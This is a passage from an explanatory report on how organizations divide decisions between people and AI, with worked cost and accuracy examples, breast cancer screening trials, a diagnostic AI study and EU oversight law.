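| Type of disagreement | Number per 100 cases | Right with a second person | Right with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 6 | 10 |

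People who received AI advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was correct. The second person had no first answer to defend and agreed with the AI much more often when it was right. But the second person also tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the first person was outvoted about half the time. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

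The rule has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more human work. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. If a reading costs $10, as in the radiology calculation, and a third of cases need a second one, 100 cases cost an extra $330 and have about 4.5 fewer errors. Each avoided error then costs roughly $75, which is a low price for catching a missed cancer but a high one for correcting a misjudged book review. An organization can also improve accuracy by giving the second reading to its best people. Regardless of the first person's skill, the rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice when the second person was average or better, and 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when the second person was one of the weaker ones.

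Advice does better when people are good enough at deciding whether to follow it. Let p be the accuracy of people and q the accuracy of the AI. After disagreeing with the AI, people accept a share h of its correct advice and a share f of its wrong advice. In the model that Berger and colleagues use, which assumes independent errors, advice beats the rule if

(1 − p)q(h − p) > p(1 − q)(f − (1 − p)).

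The left side is the gain from accepting correct advice more often than a second person would agree with it, and the right side is the loss from accepting wrong advice more often. When the AI is much more accurate than people, people can meet this condition just by following it more, even if they can't tell good advice from bad. In one data set, people trying to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The rule would be right about 69% of the time, because the second person is almost guessing. Someone who followed the AI in 80% of disagreements, chosen at random, would be right 80% of the time.

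When Berger and colleagues compared the rule with advice that came with explanations, the rule was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equal in two. It was less accurate in the other three, all of which involved hotel reviews.

The same model gives a limit like the one for averages. The rule beats the AI alone only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. If each person is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the AI does better alone only if it is right more than 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1). For the hotel reviews, the AI needs to be right only 52% of the time. If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, the limit is lower because they outvote a correct AI more often.

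An earlier paper by largely the same team, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compared the rule with a majority vote among three people. In six data sets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, the rule was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28 to 44% less human work. Its advantage over both people and the AI was largest when the two were about equally accurate and didn't make too many of the same errors.

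### Exaggerated reports

A formula can use only the estimates people report, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky warned that people may exaggerate to keep their influence. If a company averages a store manager's forecast of 140 units with an algorithm's forecast of 100, the result is 120. A manager who wants the result to be 140 can report 180 instead.

Exaggerating to 180 makes the forecast more accurate if the manager knows about a street festival and 140 is correct. But an overconfident manager can do the same in an ordinary week, which in effect lets the manager decide the forecast again. If the company notices the exaggeration and lowers the manager's weight to a quarter, the manager can report 260 and still get 140.

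The company can discourage exaggeration by paying managers for the accuracy of their own reports, as the radiology experiment did, rather than for the accuracy of the final forecast. It can also hide the algorithm's prediction until the manager has reported, which makes it hard for the manager to work out how much to exaggerate. Or it can use the middle of three estimates. If the algorithm predicts 100, a second manager 125 and the first manager 140, the forecast is 125, and the first manager can't raise it by reporting 180 instead. Majority votes have the same advantage, since nobody can vote "yes" more than once.

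### Weights that go out of date

Suppose the hospital adopts the best weights for the bone age example, 0.71 on the AI and 0.29 on the radiologist. Then a new version of the AI lowers its typical error from 8 to 4, and the correlation stays at 0.5. With the old weights, the combination has a typical error of 4.9, so the hospital would do better with the AI alone. Equal weights would be even worse, with a typical error of 6.2.

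The hospital can recalculate the weights after each update, and with only two estimates to combine, it may not need many cases. But it needs the true answers for those cases, which may take months or a costly panel of specialists to obtain. It also needs radiologists to keep making estimates without AI, even if the current formula gives those estimates little weight. Without them, it can't tell whether the radiologists have improved or the AI has become worse on some kinds of patients. As a compromise, the hospital could keep collecting independent human estimates for a random sample of cases.

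### Rare but decisive facts

Fixed weights do badly when one side occasionally knows something that settles the matter, as the manager did in the festival week.

For probabilities, part of the solution is to add evidence in log-odds instead of averaging percentages. Suppose the base rate is 50%, an AI that has read only a scan puts the chance of cancer at 10%, and a doctor who has seen a positive biopsy puts it at 99.9%. Averaging gives 55%, while adding the evidence gives 99.1% if the two signals are independent, so the biopsy still largely determines the result. But the formula gives the same weight to a doctor who says 99.9% out of habit. Calibrating the doctor's reports would reduce the errors caused by habitual certainty, but it would also weaken the report based on the biopsy.

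A majority vote counts each opinion equally, however strong the evidence behind it. If the first doctor has learned something decisive from the patient and the second sees only the scan, the second may side with a wrong AI and outvote the first. The hospital could give the second doctor that information without the first doctor's verdict, so that both have the evidence but still judge it separately.

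Another option is to let people suspend the rule when they can name a fact that it leaves out, but such exceptions are hard to keep rare. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician had been known to beat it. He also notes that people remember single cases that contradicted a formula better than statistics about many cases. A hospital that allows exceptions should therefore record what the rule would have decided each time and why it was set aside. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can see which kinds of reason led to better decisions than the rule's and stop accepting the others.

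## Choosing who has the final word

A hospital that buys an AI to read scans has five options for making each decision: a person alone, a person who sees the AI's prediction, the AI alone, a fixed rule, or selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. The hospital can use different arrangements for different scans.

### Comparing the options at each level of confidence

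To choose, the hospital can extend the radiology researchers' method for dividing cases to cover fixed rules too. For each range of the AI's predictions, the hospital measures errors under each arrangement on cases with known answers, then picks the arrangement with the lowest total cost of errors and staff time.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each reading by a person costs $10 and each error costs $300. Each entry shows the errors per 100 cases, with the total cost per case in brackets.

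| AI's probability of disease | Person alone | Person who sees the AI's prediction | AI alone | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 5 ($25) | 3 ($19) | 2 ($6) | 2 ($16) |
| 10% to 60% | 17 ($61) | 19 ($67) | 25 ($75) | 14 ($52) |
| Above 60% | 14 ($52) | 8 ($34) | 15 ($45) | 10 ($40) |

Here the AI should decide alone when it gives a probability below 10%, and the fixed rule should decide when the AI is uncertain. Above 60%, a person who sees the prediction does best, perhaps because a closer look can show that a suspicious spot the AI marked is harmless.

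Suppose 700 of 1,000 cases are in the lowest range, 200 in the middle and 100 in the highest. Using the best arrangement in each range leads to 50 errors and costs $18,000. Letting the AI decide every case leads to 79 errors and costs $23,700. Using the fixed rule for every case leads to 52 errors, but it requires 1,000 human readings and costs $25,600.

The best choice depends on how much errors cost. If an error cost less than $91, the AI alone would be cheapest in every range. Using a single price for all errors can also mislead, because the AI's errors in the lowest range are all missed diseases. Suppose a missed disease costs $1,800 and a false alarm $200. The AI's two misses per 100 cases in that range then cost $36 per case. If a person who sees the prediction makes three errors per 100 cases, one miss and two false alarms, that arrangement costs $32 per case, including the reading,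 and is now the better choice. The hospital can't get these prices from the data, so someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

The hospital would need about 860 readings in that range alone under each arrangement to reliably tell 14 errors per 100 from 19, or fewer if the same cases go through both. Some of the apparent advantage of the arrangement that looks best in a range will be due to luck, so the hospital should fix its policy and then test it on new cases. The test should use the full workflow, since people who receive only difficult cases may work differently from people who receive a mixture.

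When the developer updates the AI, the hospital has to repeat the comparison. If people's accuracy at each level of AI confidence stays the same, the hospital can instead recalculate the policy from the new AI's predictions, as the fact-checking researchers did. It should still check on a sample that people's accuracy hasn't changed.

### How authority affects effort

People may stop investigating cases carefully if they expect the AI to decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this as a reason to leave decisions with people even when the AI would choose better.

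In the model, an organization such as a hospital first gives authority to either a doctor or an AI. The doctor then chooses how hard to work, which determines the probability, e, of finding out what each treatment would achieve. Working harder is a greater burden on the doctor. The AI finds out with probability E, with no added burden. The one without authority can share what it has learned before the other decides. If neither has learned anything, the patient gets no treatment, an outcome with a value of zero.

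The doctor and the hospital may prefer different treatments. The doctor's favorite gives the hospital a share α of the most it could gain, and the hospital's favorite gives the doctor a share β of the most the doctor could gain. The AI recommends the hospital's favorite. As a share of the maximum, the hospital can expect

- eα + (1 − e)E if the doctor has authority;
- E + (1 − E)eα if the AI has authority.

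If the doctor worked equally hard in both cases, the hospital would never lose by giving the AI authority. But doctors gain less from investigating if the AI may make the decision anyway. If b is the doctor's gain from their favorite treatment, the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to (1 − βE)b when the doctor has authority and (1 − E)b when the AI does. Doctors therefore work at least as hard when they have the final word. Let eD be the doctor's effort with authority and eA the effort without it. When E is below α, the AI should have authority only if

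(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ eD/eA.

When E is at least α, the AI should always have it.

For example, suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.5, and the doctor would find the answer in 80% of cases without AI. Suppose also that the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. The table shows the hospital's expected result out of 100 and, in brackets, the doctor's chance of finding the answer.

| How often the AI finds the answer | Doctor has authority | AI has authority |
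|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.0 (80%) | 72.0 (80%) |
| 30% | 70.8 (68%) | 65.3 (56%) |
| 60% | 76.8 (56%) | 71.5 (32%) |
| 90% | 90.0 (44%) | 90.7 (8%) |

The AI should have the final word only when it finds the answer at least 87.5% of the time. A weak AI makes the hospital slightly worse off even if the doctor keeps the final word, because the AI can't make up for the doctor's reduced effort.

Athey and her coauthors conclude that an organization may sometimes want a worse AI than it could have. It might choose an "unreliable" AI so that people keep working on the cases the AI can't solve, or an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations people dislike so much that they work harder to avoid them. An antagonistic AI would be hard to defend in a hospital, where a patient could end up with a deliberately bad recommendation. The paper also describes two cases in which the organization always wants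 a better AI. In one, the AI is good enough to replace people, and in the other, it assists people who keep the final word.

The experiments described earlier give only limited support to the worry about effort, since seeing the AI's predictions hardly affected the fact-checkers' own evidence and didn't make the radiologists faster. But the participants worked with the AI for only hours or weeks, and doctors who use one for years may behave differently. The model also leaves out errors of judgment. The doctor in it either knows the answer or knows that they don't, so it can't represent a doctor who confidently rejects a correct prediction.

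A hospital doesn't need to estimate α and β if it measures errors while people really have the authority it plans to give them, because the results will already reflect any change in effort.

### Algorithms that learn when to ask a person

Sorting cases by the AI's confidence ignores how well people would do on each case. An AI may be unsure about a blurred scan that no radiologist could read either, and passing it on would waste the radiologist's time. Researchers have developed algorithms that use records of both the AI's and people's errors to learn which cases to pass on. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples.

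Let r(x) be 1 if the algorithm passes case x to a person and 0 if it keeps the case. A standard version of the objective is to choose r to minimize the average of

(1 − r(x)) × (loss from the AI's decision) + r(x) × (loss from the person's decision + c),

where c is the price of the person's time. The best rule passes on a case when the person's expected loss plus c is lower than the AI's expected loss. If the hospital has only enough radiologists for 300 of every 1,000 scans, it can raise c until the algorithm passes on 300.

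Developers can also train the AI together with the rule, so that training focuses on the cases the AI will decide. Suppose half of the patients have condition A and half have condition B, and radiologists are right 75% of the time about A and 90% about B. One AI is right 85% of the time about both. Another is right 95% of the time about A but only 60% about B. The first AI is more accurate by itself, at 85% against 77.5%. But if radiologists take all the B patients, accuracy is 87.5% with the first AI and 92.5% with the second, so a hospital that bought the AI with the best overall accuracy would get worse results.

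To learn the rule, developers need the details of each case, the true answer and what a person decided. The records must include the kinds of cases that the AI will decide itself, or the algorithm can't learn how well people do on them. They should also come from people working under the planned arrangement. A rule learned from radiologists who never saw the AI's predictions may send the wrong cases to radiologists who do see them. Once the system is running, the hospital must keep sending people a random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise decide, for the same reason as with a fixed rule.

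Tan and colleagues divide the work within each case instead. In their system, an AI assesses several aspects of a case, a person assesses only some of them, and the system uses all the answers to predict the outcome. In the simplest linear version, the value of asking about an aspect is the square of its weight in the final prediction times the uncertainty that remains after the AI's assessment, measured as variance. Suppose the novelty of a scientific paper has a weight of 0.5 and a remaining variance of 1, while its clarity has a weight of 0.2 and a remaining variance of 2. Asking about novelty is worth 0.25 and asking about clarity 0.08, so the system should ask the reviewer about novelty, even though the AI is less certain about clarity.

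They tested the method on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with ten aspects for each paper. It predicted the final review scores about as well as a full human review while using only 20 to 30% of the human assessments. But the target was the reviewers' own score, and the researchers treated the human assessments as the truth. So the result shows that the system can reproduce reviewers' verdicts with less work, but it doesn't show whether those verdicts were right.

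### Breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is the best-studied real example of dividing work between radiologists and AI. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, although well under 1% of the women have a cancer that screening can find.

Radiologists can miss cancers, and women whose scans look normal usually have no further tests. Researchers therefore count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Counting them partly solves the selective labels problem, because a missed cancer often becomes visible later.

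Their paper reports the latest results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them. The AI replaced the second reader for many women, but a radiologist still read every scan.

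ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes earlier analyses that found 44% less reading work and 29% more detected cancers. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's standard for "noninferior," meaning the AI group was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The difference is about 11 women, so it could easily be chance. Screening without AI found 73.8% of the cancers, and these figures imply that screening with AI found about 80.5%. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result in both groups.

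Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were probably early cancers that doctors would otherwise have found later, when they were harder to treat, but others may never have harmed the patient. The AI group had both risk scores and marks on the images, so the trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

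The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real world implementation of AI*, was larger but not randomized. It included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites, and 119 radiologists who chose whether to use the AI. Two radiologists still read each scan. The software labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist found nothing on one of the most suspicious scans, the software then showed an alert marking the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. It showed nothing for scans it could not confidently place in either group.

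This design avoids a problem seen in the radiology experiment, where uncertain predictions tended to make radiologists less accurate. It also gets the radiologist's own judgment of the most suspicious scans before the AI can influence it.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They called back about 37 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38 without it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but radiologists may have chosen to use the AI for scans that differed in ways the records didn't capture. Random assignment rules out that explanation in MASAI, so the similar increase in detection in that trial makes the German result more believable.

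Neither study let the AI clear a woman without a radiologist, but a newer trial tested this step. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a strategy in which AI removed low-risk scans from human reading, which reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% among 31,301 women. The trial was paired, so it compared both strategies on the same women.

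Norwegian data show the trade-off a hospital would face when choosing the cut-off. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women whose scans had an AI score from 1 to 10. Screening had found 688 cancers among them. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how many more scans the AI would clear for each additional cancer it missed.

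| Scores that the AI clears alone | Scans cleared | Cancers missed | Additional scans cleared per additional cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 | 3,677 |
| 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 | 2,550 |
| 1–7, or 1–9 for the densest breasts | 72.1% | 23 | 634 |
| 1–7, or 1–9 for the two densest groups | 77.0% | 33 | 490 |

If two readings cost $20 in total, the first policy saves about $73,500 for each cancer the AI misses. Moving from the third policy to the fourth saves only about $9,800 for each additional miss. A program could reasonably adopt the first policy but decline to move from the third to the fourth. But these counts are small, and they include only cancers that radiologists had found. They exclude any that radiologists missed but the AI scored as high-risk, so the AI might do better in practice than they suggest.

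### When the AI is much more accurate

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that it uses a simulated panel of experts to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

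| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A gap this large leaves little room for useful overrides. Suppose the AI's errors are unrelated to those of physicians with reference materials. In 100 complex cases, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in 53, and the physician would be right and the AI wrong in only 6. A physician with the final word who correctly overrode the AI in all 6 would still do worse than the AI alone if they also rejected more than 6 of its 53 correct diagnoses. If physicians were right 75% of the time, the numbers would be 21 and 13, and a physician would need much less skill at choosing between the diagnoses to improve on the AI. Opportunities for useful overrides would be even fewer if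 the AI and physicians tended to get the same cases wrong.

But the study tested only two of the five arrangements, the AI alone and individual physicians alone. It can't show how well physicians would do with the system's advice, or how well a fixed rule would do. General physicians in a real hospital can also consult specialists about a baffling case, but the study included no specialist teams.

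The simulation also leaves out examining the patient, getting a history from someone who may be confused or frightened, and noticing findings that nobody asked about. The journal cases are unusual by design, so a system that looks for rare diseases could do very well on them and still order too many tests for the many patients who will recover without treatment. Microsoft estimated the costs of the tests, and a cheaper version of the system was still right on 81% of the complex cases, but a correct diagnosis at a low cost doesn't show that patients would live longer or suffer less.

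Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar point about another study, published in *Science*. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he noted that the task was to suggest diagnoses as a second opinion, not to manage patients or make decisions in real time.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This should show whether the gap remains with real patients. To decide who should have the final word, a hospital would also need to compare patient outcomes under each arrangement.

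### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Accountability is one reason to want a person to decide, even if an AI makes fewer errors. If a decision ruins someone's life, somebody should have to answer for it, and an AI can't be punished or feel responsible. However, the law can hold the hospital or the developer responsible. Giving a doctor formal authority may even weaken accountability, because a doctor who approves a hundred AI results an hour has no real chance to catch mistakes but is easy to blame for them. For accountability to mean much, the person needs enough time and information to reach a different decision from the AI's.

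People also have an interest in being heard. A defendant may want to explain a missed court date to someone who can understand the explanation and change the decision. This can matter to the defendant even if it doesn't make the judge's predictions more accurate. But giving a person the final word doesn't guarantee a hearing, and many of the judges described earlier decided from written files. A court could also let a person hear the defendant and establish the facts, then use a formula only for the prediction.

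Contestability means that people can challenge a decision and get it changed, which is easier if they know the reasons for it. A defendant's lawyer can check every point of a simple risk score, but can't check a neural network in the same way. A judge's private impression is also hard to check, and the reasons a judge gives may not be the ones that mattered. An organization could automate the first decision and let people appeal to a human. That may work for someone who knows that a bank has rejected their loan, but not for a woman whose cancer the AI missed, because she has no reason to appeal until she becomes ill.

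Finally, people can catch failures that affect many cases at once, as some of the child welfare workers did when their risk tool malfunctioned. The AI's average accuracy before the fault doesn't reflect this benefit. But people can catch such failures only if they form their own judgments and see the affected cases, and under selective automation nobody looks at the scans that the AI clears.

Reading a random sample of those scans may not be enough when the disease is rare. Under the first Norwegian policy, 1,000 cleared scans contain about 0.3 known cancers on average. If a fault made the AI miss ten times as many cancers as usual, that number would rise to about 2.7, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Running the AI on 100 scans from women known to have cancer would be much more informative. It would normally miss about 2 cancers, but about 22 with the fault. The test scans would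 have to come from recent patients and every type of scanner in use, or they might not trigger the fault. With such tests, people can protect patients from a faulty AI without having the final word on every scan.

### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many medical devices, systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that help judges apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

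These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

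Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that fits the system's risks and the way people use it, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision. The rules are stricter for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two qualified people must generally confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and limits automation more directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organization relies on consent or a contract, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view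 and contest the decision. These rights are close to the interests in being heard and in contestability.

Adding a person who approves whatever the AI recommends may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. An organization whose staff almost always follow the AI could therefore face stricter rules than one whose staff often override it, even if those overrides make decisions worse.

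The main objection to relying on a right to override is that most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had that right and did worse than the algorithm. Article 14 says that overseers should be aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much (automation bias), but it doesn't mention the tendency to rely on it too little, which was more common among the radiologists and judges in these studies. The Act sets accuracy requirements for the AI but doesn't require overseers to improve its decisions.

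If an organization's records show that overrides are making its decisions worse, it can't abolish overrides for a high-risk system. But it could require a stated reason or a second opinion before an override takes effect.
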